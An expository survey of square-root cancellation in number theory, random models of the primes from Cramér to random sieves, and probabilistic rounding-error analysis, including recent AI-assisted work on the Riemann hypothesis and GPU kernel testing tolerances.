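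√x × exp((ln x)^(1/2) (ln ln x)^(5/2+ε)).

For large x, this bound is smaller than x^(1/2+δ) for any fixed δ > 0. But if we ignore the ε and take the unspecified constant to be 1, it improves on the trivial bound x, which assumes nothing about the signs, only when x has more than about 1.3 million digits.

### Gauss and Kloosterman sums

For some sums, algebra gives square-root cancellation without unproved assumptions. The terms are often arrows of length 1 in the plane, which cancel when they point in different directions. The squared length of their sum is the sum, over all ordered pairs of arrows, of the cosine of the angle between them. Each arrow paired with itself contributes 1.

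The quadratic Gauss sum for an odd prime p has one arrow of length 1 for each n from 0 to p − 1, turned through n²/p of a full circle. The angle between arrows m and n is (m² − n²)/p of a circle, which equals (2nh + h²)/p when m = n + h. For any fixed h that is not a multiple of p, 2nh + h² leaves each remainder on division by p exactly once as n runs from 0 to p − 1. The angles are then evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to 0. Only the p pairs with m = n remain, and each contributes 1 to the squared length, so the Gauss sum has length exactly √p.

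For p = 5, the squares of 0 through 4 leave remainders 0, 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the quadratic Gauss sum is 1 + 4 cos 72°, which is √5.

This is the variance calculation for coin tosses, except that the products of different terms add up to exactly zero in a single fixed case, so the calculation doesn't use probability.

A Kloosterman sum adds p − 1 arrows, one for each whole number n from 1 to p − 1. The arrow for n points at an angle of (an + bn′)/p of a circle, where a and b are whole numbers that are not multiples of p, and n′ is the number from 1 to p − 1 for which nn′ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. If b stays fixed and a takes every value from 0 to p − 1, the products of different terms again cancel. The average squared length of the sum is then p − 1, so its typical size is about √p.

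That average allows a few much larger sums, but André Weil ruled them out in 1948 by proving that every Kloosterman sum has size at most 2√p. He wrote the sum as −(α + β), where α and β are complex numbers that come from counting solutions of an equation in finite number systems. He had already proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for such systems, which shows that α and β each have size exactly √p.

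For p = 1,000,003, the triangle inequality gives a bound of 1,000,002 and Weil's bound is about 2,000, while the typical size is about 1,000. If the million sums with b = 1 behaved like independent draws from a bell curve with the same typical size, the largest would be about 5,000. Weil's bound rules out values that would be expected in this random model. It is also nearly the best possible for large p, since Nicholas Katz's 1988 theorem on the distribution of these sums shows that some come close to 2√p.

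### Random multiplicative functions

If m and n share no prime factor, the Möbius function satisfies μ(mn) = μ(m)μ(n), so its values at different numbers are closely related. To study the effect of such relations, mathematicians replace μ with a random function f that has a similar property. For every prime p, f(p) is an arrow of length 1 in an independent random direction. The rule f(mn) = f(m)f(n), where multiplying arrows adds their angles, then determines all the other values. The first million values therefore depend on only 78,498 random choices, one for each prime up to a million.

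Any two different terms are still uncorrelated, because different numbers have different prime factorisations and a random angle always remains between them. The variance of the sum up to x is therefore about x. Henry Helson conjectured that the sum is nevertheless typically smaller than √x. According to *A model problem for multiplicative chaos in number theory* (2021), the truth of this was far from clear, and earlier work by Harper, Ashkan Nikeghbali and Maksym Radziwiłł had suggested the opposite. Then Harper (2017), in *Moments of random multiplicative functions, I*, proved Helson right. The average absolute value of the sum has order

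√x / (ln ln x)^(1/4).

The saving is slight. The factor (ln ln x)^(1/4) is about 1.4 at x = 10¹⁶ and 1.5 at x = 10¹⁰⁰.

For a sum of independent signs, a fourth-power argument shows that the typical size is comparable to the standard deviation. That argument fails here because the average fourth power of the sum's absolute value grows too quickly. It equals the number of ways to choose a, b, c and d up to x with ab = cd, which grows like x² ln x, faster than the square of the variance. Rare, very large values can therefore account for much of the variance.

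If n = pm with p a large prime, then f(n) = f(p)f(m), so the terms that share the same p add up to f(p) times a shorter sum, over m up to x/p. Once the values of f at the small primes are fixed, the directions f(p) are still random and independent. Given the shorter sums, the variance of the whole sum is therefore the sum of their squared lengths. But all the shorter sums depend on the same small primes, and when the values at those primes happen to line up, many of the shorter sums become large at once. These rare cases raise the average variance to x, while in most cases the variance is nearer x/√(ln ln x), whose square root is Harper's typical size.

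The theorem concerns random functions, so it gives no bound on M(x). *Harper's beyond square-root conjecture for random matrices* (2026) notes that a conjecture of Harper's, if true, would also imply cancellation in Möbius sums.

### Zeros of the zeta function, 2024 to 2026

Mathematicians could not rule out zeros off the line with real part 1/2, but they could limit their number. A zero off the line forces certain sums of N terms to be unusually large. In these sums, the term for each integer n is a coefficient of size at most 1 times an arrow that turns at speed ln n as a height t increases. Over a long range of heights, such a sum typically has size at most about √N, so bounding how often it exceeds some larger value limits the number of zeros off the line.

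In *New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials* (2024), Larry Guth and James Maynard improved this bound for values near N^(3/4). They put the arrows into a matrix with one row for each height at which the sum is large, then bounded the matrix's operator norm using the sum of the sixth powers of its singular values. This showed that at most about T^0.556 zeros up to height T can have real part 3/4 or more, improving on the exponent of 0.6 that had stood since Albert Ingham's work in 1940.

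*Large Value Estimates for Dirichlet Polynomials with Characters and Zero Density* (2025) extended the method to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to ζ and are used to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. *Zero density estimates for GL_2 automorphic L-functions* (2026) extended it to another family of L-functions, whose coefficients need not be bounded.

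On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished AI model. One claimed that ζ has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and another gave the weaker boundary 11/12. Either result would be the first to bound M(x) by a power of x with exponent below 1. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports that some papers from the release later needed correction or withdrawal. But human experts worked through the zeta proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and Alexander Dunn called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". kwnorton, in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, cites an account of 22 October in which Dunn said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, while he and others continued to review it. Neither manuscript had clearly completed journal peer review by the end of that month.

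Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, followed on 20 November. It implies the conclusions of both OpenAI manuscripts, whether or not their own arguments are sound. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the maintainers of Lean's main mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof are correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

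The hard part of the proof also obtains near square-root cancellation from algebra. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a one-sided bound of x^(1/2+9ε) on certain combinations of sums over primes, which holds for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. A zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict this bound. The bound comes from algebraic objects attached to the primes, and the argument developed from a method Sergei Stepanov devised to prove results like Weil's.

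The first version was about 17 million lines long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one program checked the full exported proof, about 62 gigabytes, in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks too.

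Both versions also cover Dirichlet L-functions, so counting zeros off the line is no longer necessary for these or for ζ. The proof does not cover the family in the 2026 extension of Guth and Maynard's method. Guth and Maynard's bounds on large values also remain useful, because they allow arbitrary coefficients of size at most 1 and do not follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

A proof that people can read from start to finish is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide of 22 November still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, listed the problem as unsolved that day, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mathematicians are checking a separate 900-page draft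 proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

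## The random model of the primes and its failures since 1936

Mathematicians can predict a great deal about the primes by treating them as random, although whether a number is prime is not a matter of chance. The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér published the standard model in 1936. Some of its predictions are accurate, but others are wrong because it leaves out dependences between numbers.

### Cramér's model

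By the prime number theorem, about 1 in ln n of the integers near n are prime. Cramér imagined drawing one ball independently from each of an infinite row of urns containing black and white balls, where the chance of drawing white from urn n is 1/ln n for every n above 2. The number n counts as "prime" if its ball is white. *The Distribution of Maximal Prime Gaps in Cramér's Probabilistic Model of Primes* (Kourbatov, 2014) quotes Cramér's caution that a property of almost all such sequences need not hold for the real primes, although it may suggest a theorem that can be proved by other methods.

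The expected number of random primes up to x is the sum of 1/ln n, which is close to the integral of 1/ln t, written li(x). The draws are independent, so their variances add up to about x/ln x, and the count typically differs from li(x) by about √(x/ln x). At x = 10¹², li(x) is about 37.6 billion and the typical difference is about 190,000.

For twin primes, such as 11 and 13, the model multiplies two probabilities of about 1/ln n, which gives roughly x/(ln x)² pairs up to x.

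Soundararajan derives the prediction for the largest gap in *Small gaps between prime numbers*. After a prime p, the chance that the next h numbers are all composite is about (1 − 1/ln p)ʰ, or e^(−h/ln p). The average gap is therefore about ln p, and a gap longer than c(ln p)² has probability about p^(−c). Each n is prime with probability 1/ln n, so the expected number of such gaps is the sum of n^(−c)/ln n over all n. This sum is finite if c is above 1, so almost surely only finitely many gaps that long occur. If c is below 1, the sum is infinite, and because the draws are independent, there are almost surely infinitely many such gaps. The largest gap up to x should therefore be close to (ln x)², and Cramér conjectured that the same is true of the real primes.

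Computations agree with this so far. Kourbatov cites a check of all primes up to 4 × 10¹⁸, in which every gap was shorter than (ln p)² except those after 2, 3 and 7. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) reports that, among large primes up to 10¹⁸, the largest gap relative to (ln p)² is the gap of 1,132 after 1,693,182,318,746,371, which is 92% of (ln p)². Proved bounds are much weaker, even assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Near 4 × 10¹⁸, the average gap is about 43 and (ln x)² is about 1,835, but the bound Cramér derived from the hypothesis, of order √x ln x, is about 86 billion if we take the unspecified constant to be 1.

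### Pairs of primes

The calculation that predicts infinitely many twin primes also predicts infinitely many primes n for which n + 1 is prime. But one of n and n + 1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use this example to separate two ways a heuristic estimate can fail. First, it can be wrong by chance. They estimate about 1 twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are 4. Second, someone can notice a relation between the events, and then even a conclusion with estimated probability 1 can turn out to be false.

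Parity makes twin primes more common than the model predicts. If n is odd, then n + 2 is too, so both are odd with probability 1/2 instead of the 1/4 that independence would give. The other primes have smaller effects in the opposite direction. For neither number to be a multiple of 3, n must leave remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3 instead of 4/9. The correction factor for each prime is the true probability divided by the probability under independence.

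| Prime | Chance that it divides neither n nor n + 2 | Chance if independent | Factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.367 |

The product over all primes converges to 1.3203, so the corrected prediction is about 30% higher. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured this formula by a different argument in 1923, thirteen years before Cramér's model. The same correction works for any pattern of primes. For n, n + 2 and n + 4, one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3, so the factor for the prime 3 is zero, and the only such triple of primes is 3, 5 and 7.

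There are 1,870,585,220 twin prime pairs up to 10¹². The uncorrected prediction, the sum of 1/(ln n)², is about 1.417 billion. *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* gives the corrected prediction as 1,870,559,868, which is only 25,352 too low. Nobody has proved the corrected formula, and Pintz (2007) points out in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* that nobody can disprove the uncorrected one either.

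Terence Tao stated the reasoning behind both versions as two heuristics in a 2012 blog post. The basic heuristic treats events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. The advanced heuristic applies when events have a known correlation and nobody suspects a further one, and it treats them as independent once the cause of the known correlation is fixed. For twin primes, that cause is the remainder when n is divided by each small prime.

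Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this probabilistic kind for over 75% of them. About 30% of the problems had one based on Cramér's model. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they judged the arguments themselves.

Cramér's model is wrong about individual patterns but can still be right about them on average. The correction factor for two primes at distance h is 0 if h is odd, 1.32 if h is 2 or 4, and 2.64 if h is 6. Averaged over all distances, it is 1. Patrick Gallagher used the corresponding fact for larger patterns to show that a sufficiently uniform form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjectures implies one of Cramér's predictions. This prediction is that the number of primes in an interval of length ln x near x has an average of one and follows a Poisson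 distribution, the usual law for counts of rare independent events. About 37% of such intervals should therefore contain no primes. *Biases in the distribution of primes in short intervals* (2026) assumes a strong uniform version of the conjectures and derives smaller corrections to the Poisson prediction.

### Maier's theorem on short intervals

Pintz writes that until 1985 mathematicians generally expected the model to fail only on local questions such as these. On longer intervals, the effects of small primes seemed bound to average out. In the model, an interval of length (ln x)^λ near x, with λ above 2, contains on average (ln x)^(λ−1) random primes, which grows faster than ln x. By Bernstein's inequality, the chance of a 1% deviation from this average is smaller than any fixed power of 1/x for large x. A union bound over all starting points then shows that such deviations almost surely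 stop occurring once x is large enough.

Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the primes don't behave as the random model predicts. However large λ is, the number of primes exceeds the model's prediction by at least some fixed percentage in infinitely many intervals of length (ln x)^λ, and falls short by at least some fixed percentage in infinitely many others.

His proof arranges integers in a matrix. Let P be the product of all primes up to z. Row r of the matrix is the interval of integers from rP + 1 to rP + y. Each step down a column adds P, which doesn't change the remainder on division by any prime up to z. If a column's first number is a multiple of one of these primes, so is every other number in the column, and the column contains no primes. A theorem of Gallagher's about primes in arithmetic progressions implies that the remaining columns contain nearly equal numbers of primes, provided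 that z is suitably chosen and the matrix has enough rows. The number of primes in the matrix therefore depends on how many columns remain, which is the number of integers from 1 to y with no prime factor up to z.

For z = 1,000, P has 416 digits. If y is a million, the remaining columns correspond to 1 and the primes between 1,000 and a million, 78,331 in all. But an average stretch of a million integers contains about 81,000 integers with no prime factor up to 1,000. In a sufficiently tall matrix, the average row would therefore contain about 3% fewer primes than expected, so some row must have a shortage at least that large.

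If the rows have length y = zᵘ with u fixed, the ratio of remaining columns to the expected number approaches e^γ ω(u) as z grows, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and ω is a function that Aleksandr Buchstab studied in 1937. The limit is 0.89 at u = 2 and 1.01 at u = 2.76. As u increases, the limit keeps moving above and below 1 by ever smaller amounts. Since P is roughly eᶻ, the rows can lie near numbers x whose logarithm is not much larger than z, which makes zᵘ comparable to a power of ln x. If a row is longer than the interval we want, some piece of it with the right length has at least the same excess or shortage.

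The rows in Maier's construction make up a tiny fraction of all intervals of their length. Atle Selberg had already shown, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all intervals much longer than (ln x)² contain close to the expected number of primes. Cramér's model is therefore right about typical intervals of this length but wrong about the extreme ones. Even the deviations in Maier's rows are extremely small, according to *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026).

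Some very short intervals should contain far more primes than average. *Faster enumeration of primes* explains that, for any fixed length y, the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts that some intervals of that length contain about y/ln y primes, even among arbitrarily large numbers. Near 10¹⁰⁰, an interval of length 1,000 has about 4 primes on average, while 1,000/ln 1,000 is about 145. Proving a good upper bound for every interval in a given range would require ruling out such dense intervals there, and nobody knows how.

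Pandey and Woo (2023), in *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes*, apply Maier's method to some patterns of several primes, such as four equally spaced primes, but their result does not cover twin primes. For a pattern of t primes, Buchstab's ratio is raised to the power t, so the deviations can be much larger than for single primes.

### Primes are more regular than the model

Pintz found another contradiction, concerning the number of primes up to x. In 1920 Cramér had proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the squared difference between this number and li(x), averaged over all x up to Y, has order at most Y/(ln Y)². His later model predicts order Y/ln Y. The real differences should therefore usually be smaller than the model's by a factor of at least about √(ln x), and actual counts agree.

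| x | li(x) minus the number of primes | √x/ln x | Typical difference in Cramér's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 754 | 543 | 2,330 |
| 10¹² | 38,263 | 36,191 | 190,240 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3,214,632 | 2,714,000 | 16,475,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 222,744,644 | 217,100,000 | 1,474,000,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 17,146,907,278 | 18,100,000,000 | 134,500,000,000 |

These differences are tiny as a fraction of the number of primes, and Pintz considers this contradiction quantitatively much less significant than Maier's. But this contradiction appears in an average over all x, while Maier's theorem concerns rare intervals.

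This failure is also harder to repair. Suppose a new model starts with a set of possible primes between x/2 and x, which includes all the real ones, and keeps each member independently with probability q. The expected count has to be about x/(2 ln x), so the variance is about (1 − q)x/(2 ln x). To match Cramér's theorem, 1 − q can be at most of order 1/ln x, which means the model must keep nearly every number in the set. Independent choices can therefore reproduce the regularity of the primes only if nearly every number in the set is already prime.

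Twin primes seem to lack this extra regularity. In *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, Brent (2014) found computationally that the model, with the Hardy–Littlewood correction, fits twin primes better than the original model fits primes. Up to 10¹², the predicted number of twin prime pairs is off by 25,352, about 0.6 times the square root of the number of pairs, which is an ordinary size for a random fluctuation. For primes, the ratio is 0.2 at 10¹² and 0.13 at 10²⁴. Brent attributes the difference to the connection between primes and the zeros of the zeta function.

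### Granville's model

In 1995, Andrew Granville proposed a model that treats small primes exactly. It discards every number near x that has a prime factor up to a limit slightly below ln x. It then selects each remaining number independently, with the probability raised to keep the overall density at 1/ln x. If the limit were 7, for example, 48 of every 210 numbers would remain, so the model would multiply each one's probability by 210/48, or about 4.4.

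The corrected version of Cramér's model gives the Hardy–Littlewood formula for twin primes and also reproduces Maier's irregularities. Pintz observes that someone who had made this correction in the 1930s could have combined the new model with Buchstab's theorem to predict Maier's result decades before Maier proved it.

The change also affects the largest gap. An interval of length about (ln x)² that starts at a multiple of all the small primes contains only about 0.89 times the usual number of candidates, for the same reason as in Maier's matrix with u = 2. The chance that such an interval, of length y, contains no primes therefore rises from e^(−y/ln x) to about e^(−0.89y/ln x), which equals 1/x when y is 1.1229(ln x)². There are enough of these starting points for gaps of nearly this length to occur. Granville's model therefore predicts that the largest gap is at least about 1.12(ln x)²,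 which contradicts Cramér's conjecture that the constant is 1.

The known prime gaps are not enough to decide between the two constants. Weber (2021), in *Critical probabilistic characteristics of the Cramér model for primes and arithmetical properties*, cautions that 10¹⁸ might be a very small number for this question. The Mertens conjecture also had extensive numerical support before it was disproved.

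Discarding candidates with small factors also helps in computation. Legendre's conjecture says that there is always a prime between two consecutive squares. *An algorithm and computation to verify Legendre's Conjecture up to 3.33·10¹³* (2024) uses Cramér's model to estimate how many numbers a search must test before it finds a prime. Numbers that share no prime factor with a fixed integer M are prime more often, so a search among them needs fewer tests.

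Such a model can be part of a proof. *The Exceptional Set in Goldbach's Problem with two Chen Primes* (2025) proves that a Cramér model and the primes have nearly the same Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence follows each regular wave. The proof can use the model in place of the primes because the error from this replacement is bounded.

### A random sieve

Banks and colleagues instead randomize the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds the primes up to n by deleting the multiples of each prime p up to √n, except p itself. These multiples leave remainder 0 when divided by p. The random sieve chooses a remainder at random for each p, independently of the other primes, and deletes every number with that remainder. A number n belongs to the model if it survives the deletions for every prime up to about n^0.56. Stopping at √n would leave about 12% too many numbers.

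The survivors are not independent. The random choice for the prime 2 deletes either all the odd numbers or all the even ones, so two consecutive numbers never both survive. For any pattern, the probability of surviving the deletions for each prime exactly matches the one in the Hardy–Littlewood formula. Banks and colleagues prove that this formula holds in the model with an error of roughly √x for a wide range of patterns. Granville's model has a much larger error because it leaves out the effect of primes above its limit.

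| Model | Fixed in advance | Random | Twin primes up to x | Largest gap up to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér's | The density 1/ln n | Each number separately | x/(ln x)² | (ln x)² |
| Granville's | The density, and which numbers have a prime factor up to almost ln x | Each remaining number separately | 1.32x/(ln x)² | At least 1.12(ln x)² |
| Random sieve | One remainder deleted for each prime up to n^0.56 | Which remainder | 1.32x/(ln x)² | At least 1.12(ln x)² |

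The last two entries are lower bounds because the exact prediction depends on an unsolved worst-case problem. The problem is to choose one remainder for each prime up to about √(y/ln y) and delete the numbers with those remainders from an interval of length y, so that as few numbers as possible survive. Choosing remainder 0 for every prime leaves about y/ln y numbers. Many mathematicians believe that no other choice leaves far fewer, and if so, the largest gap in both models is close to 1.12(ln x)². But the best proved lower bound on the number of survivors is about 4y ln ln y/(ln y)², so the largest gap could exceed 1.12(ln x)² by a factor of up to ln ln x/(2 ln ln ln x), which grows without limit, though very slowly.

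Banks and colleagues also showed that the gaps would sometimes exceed any fixed multiple of (ln x)² if certain Dirichlet L-functions had real zeros extremely close to 1. Mathematicians widely believe that no such zeros exist, but Banks and colleagues call the question a famous unsolved problem. Their result indicates that fully understanding the smallest number of survivors requires solving it.

The random sieve avoids Pintz's argument against independent choices, but it may still have the wrong global fluctuations. Banks and colleagues prove a variance bound of the same order as the variance in Cramér's model, which doesn't settle whether the sieve's count is as regular as that of the real primes.

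Even a convincing random model does not bring a proof closer for some questions. Gilbreath's conjecture says that if you start with the list of primes and repeatedly replace the list with the absolute differences between neighbouring entries, every new list begins with 1. In *Progress on Gilbreath's conjecture*, Cook (2026) reports that Tao and two coauthors have analysed a random process designed to imitate this calculation. Tao explains heuristically why the conjecture is plausible, but he considers even the first step towards making this argument rigorous "far out of reach".

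## Rounding errors from rule of thumb to theorem, 1947 to 2026

Rounding errors, like the primes, are not random. The same calculation, repeated in the same order on the same machine, produces the same errors. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine nevertheless treated them as random in a 1947 paper on inverting large matrices. Many numerical analysts have since done the same, because bounds that assume nothing about the signs of the errors are usually far too large.

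### Floating-point numbers and the worst case

A floating-point number consists of a fixed number p of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore doubles at each power of two. In half precision, which has p = 11, the gap is 1 between 1,024 and 2,048, and 2 between 2,048 and 4,096.

After each operation, the machine replaces the exact result z with the nearest number it can store, z(1 + δ). Unless z is too large or too close to zero for the format, |δ| is at most u = 2⁻ᵖ, the unit roundoff. In half precision, u is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005.

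The inner product of two vectors a and b of length n is a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ. Suppose the machine adds the products from left to right. The first product is rounded once itself, and then n − 1 more times as part of the running sum, so it picks up n factors of the form 1 + δ. No other product picks up more. The computed result is

a₁b₁(1 + θ₁) + … + aₙbₙ(1 + θₙ),

where no |θᵢ| exceeds (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. Since 1 + u ≤ 1/(1 − u) and (1 − u)ⁿ ≥ 1 − nu, this is at most

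1/(1 − nu) − 1 = nu/(1 − nu),

provided that nu is below 1. By the triangle inequality, the error in the inner product is then at most nu/(1 − nu) times |a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|. If all the products have the same sign, this factor bounds the relative error. If the products largely cancel, the relative error can be much larger, because the result is small but the errors need not be.

### The rule of thumb

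If we ignore products of two or more errors, the total error is a sum δ₁t₁ + δ₂t₂ + …, where each δ is a rounding error of size at most u and the t's depend on the data. The worst case is u(|t₁| + |t₂| + …). If the signs of the rounding errors are unrelated, the typical size is at most u√(t₁² + t₂² + …), which can be smaller by a factor of up to the square root of the number of terms.

James Wilkinson advised replacing the constants in error bounds by their square roots in practice. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, trace this advice to his 1963 book *Rounding Errors in Algebraic Processes*. They also quote Peter Henrici, who warned in 1963 that the errors were clearly not independent in some cases and called finding the conditions under which they behave independently a "fascinating if difficult problem". William Kahan titled a 1996 paper *The improbability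 of probabilistic error analyses for numerical computations*, though he accepted that uncorrelated random variables might still be a useful model.

### Higham and Mary's theorem

More than half a century after Wilkinson's advice, Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, turned it into a theorem for a wide class of algorithms. They assume that the errors δ₁, …, δₙ are independent, have mean zero and never exceed u in absolute value. Then for any λ > 0, the product (1 + δ₁) … (1 + δₙ) differs from 1 by at most

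exp(λ√n u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1,

except with probability at most 2 exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). When λ√n u is small, the bound is close to λ√n u.

The proof takes the logarithm of the product, which gives a sum of n independent terms, each of size at most u/(1 − u), and applies Hoeffding's inequality. Even when δ has mean zero, the mean of log(1 + δ) is not exactly zero, but its size is at most u²/(1 − u). This bound accounts for the second term in the exponent.

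An inner product involves n such products of factors, one for each θᵢ, so a union bound multiplies the failure probability by n. λ only has to grow like √(ln n) to compensate. Higham and Mary calculate that λ = 13 is enough for solving systems of up to 10¹⁰ linear equations.

For an inner product of length 2,048 in half precision, nu equals 1 and the classical factor nu/(1 − nu) is infinite. Even the sharper bound, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, is about 1.72, which allows an error larger than the answer. But √n u is about 0.02. With a failure probability of 1%, λ is about 5.1 and the theorem's bound is 0.12.

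Actual errors are usually smaller than this. Higham and Mary computed 5,000 single-precision inner products of vectors with random entries between 0 and 1, and the bound with λ = 1 failed only once. In their tests on matrices from real applications, the bound with λ = 1 failed for 2 of 1,139 matrix factorizations and 1 of 944 systems of equations, and the bound with λ = 2.26 held in every case.

### Errors with mean zero given the past

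Independence is an implausible assumption for a running sum, because an early rounding error changes the next partial sum and so affects how the machine rounds it. Higham and Mary's *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* (2020) replaced independence with mean independence, which requires only that each error has mean zero given all the earlier ones. The errors are then martingale differences, so Azuma's inequality can take the place of Hoeffding's.

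Ipsen and Zhou state a similar theorem for errors that have mean zero but need not be independent. Their proof also assumes that each error has mean zero given the earlier errors. The proof needs this assumption, because errors that are all copies of one coin toss also have mean zero but do not cancel.

The 2020 paper also proves much smaller bounds for random data with mean zero, because the error at each step is proportional to the current partial sum. If the data are all positive, the k-th partial sum has size about k. Adding the squares of the errors and taking the square root gives a total of order n^1.5 u, or √n u relative to the sum of the absolute values. If the data have random signs, the data cancel as well as the errors, so the k-th partial sum has size only about √k. The total error is then of order nu, and the relative error is about u, however long the sum is.

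### When the errors have the same sign

Half precision can store every whole number up to 2,048, so a program that starts from 0 and repeatedly adds 1 makes no error until the sum reaches 2,048. The next exact sum, 2,049, lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, the two nearest numbers that half precision can store. Under the standard rule for ties, the result rounds to the one whose last stored binary digit is 0, which is 2,048. The sum stays at 2,048 however many more ones the program adds.

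From then on, every addition makes the same error of −1. The computed sum of 4,096 ones is half the true sum, although √n u is only 0.03. This is called stagnation. No choice of λ fixes the probabilistic bound for long sums like this one, because the errors no longer have mean zero.

Stagnation also affects sums of varied positive numbers. Higham and Mary computed an inner product of length 100 million in single precision, with random entries between 0 and 1. The error followed the probabilistic bound for about the first million steps, then grew faster than the bound and exceeded it. The rounding errors averaged close to zero during the first million steps, but their average was clearly negative after that.

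The spacing of the numbers explains the change. Once the sum passes 2²³, or about 8.4 million, single precision can store only whole numbers. A product below 1/2 then adds nothing, while a larger one adds 1. About 85% of the products are below 1/2, so the average step adds about 0.15 instead of the correct 0.25. At 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, the spacing becomes 2 and the sum stops growing. The true inner product is about 25 million, so the final error is at least 32%, whereas √n u is 0.06%.

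Ipsen and Zhou found the same failure with a different distribution. They set the failure probability at 10⁻¹⁶, which practically rules out bad luck. For vectors whose entries all had the same sign, their bound held for lengths up to about a million and then failed, and sorting the products by size made no difference. They suggest that a better model might give the errors a bias that depends on the length.

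Rounding errors can also accumulate in one direction long before stagnation. If all the products are equal, every addition makes the same rounding error until the sum passes the next power of two, because the step and the gap between representable numbers stay constant. In Higham and Mary's tests with such vectors, the error grew faster than √n. They note that Harry Huskey and Douglas Hartree had already seen successive errors reinforce each other on ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

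### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding makes the assumption true by choosing the direction of each rounding at random. If x lies a fraction f of the way from one floating-point number to the next, the machine rounds up with probability f and down with probability 1 − f. The average result is then exactly x, as El Arar, Sohier and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Rounding Variance and Probabilistic Bounds*, show in one line. For a gap of length g, rounding up makes an error of (1 − f)g and rounding down an error of −fg, so the mean error is

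f(1 − f)g − (1 − f)fg = 0.

The errors are still not independent, because earlier errors affect f and g, but each has mean zero whatever happened earlier in the calculation. Connolly, Higham and Mary proved this in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* (2021) and restated the 2019 theorem under this weaker assumption.

When a program adds 1 to 2,048 in half precision, stochastic rounding gives 2,048 or 2,050 with equal probability. The sum of 10,000 ones then has mean 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 160, whereas rounding to nearest always gives 2,048. Connolly (2021) writes in *Stochastic Rounding* that the method avoids stagnation by sometimes jumping in the "wrong" direction. However, a single error can be almost as large as the gap between adjacent representable numbers, instead of at most half that gap, and two runs of the same program can give different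 answers.

*A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (Hallman, 2021) extended the guarantee to longer sums. Its bound remains useful until λ√n u reaches about 1 and holds for stochastic rounding without further assumptions. The table uses λ = 9.

| Format | Unit roundoff u | Length at which nu = 1 | Length at which 9√n u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 2⁻²⁴ | 16,777,216 | 3.5 × 10¹² |
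| Half precision | 2⁻¹¹ | 2,048 | 52,000 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 256 | 810 |

Mean independence also makes the errors uncorrelated, so Chebyshev's inequality applies. El Arar and colleagues found that Chebyshev's inequality gives a better bound than the exponential inequalities for failure probabilities of about 24% or more. For any fixed failure probability, it also gives a better bound once n is large enough. They reported in 2022 that most computers had no hardware for stochastic rounding, although Graphcore's processors and Intel's experimental Loihi chip did.

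### Testing GPU kernels in 2026

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor. Many kernels for neural networks store numbers in 16 bits or fewer. Two correct kernels can give different outputs because they add the same terms in a different order, so developers usually accept any output within a fixed tolerance of a reference result. Choosing this tolerance is difficult. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes a test in the vLLM library that used absolute and relative tolerances of 0.5 and missed a bug that corrupted outputs. The default tolerances of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, were too strict and rejected 24% of correct runs of kernels from another library, Liger-Kernel.

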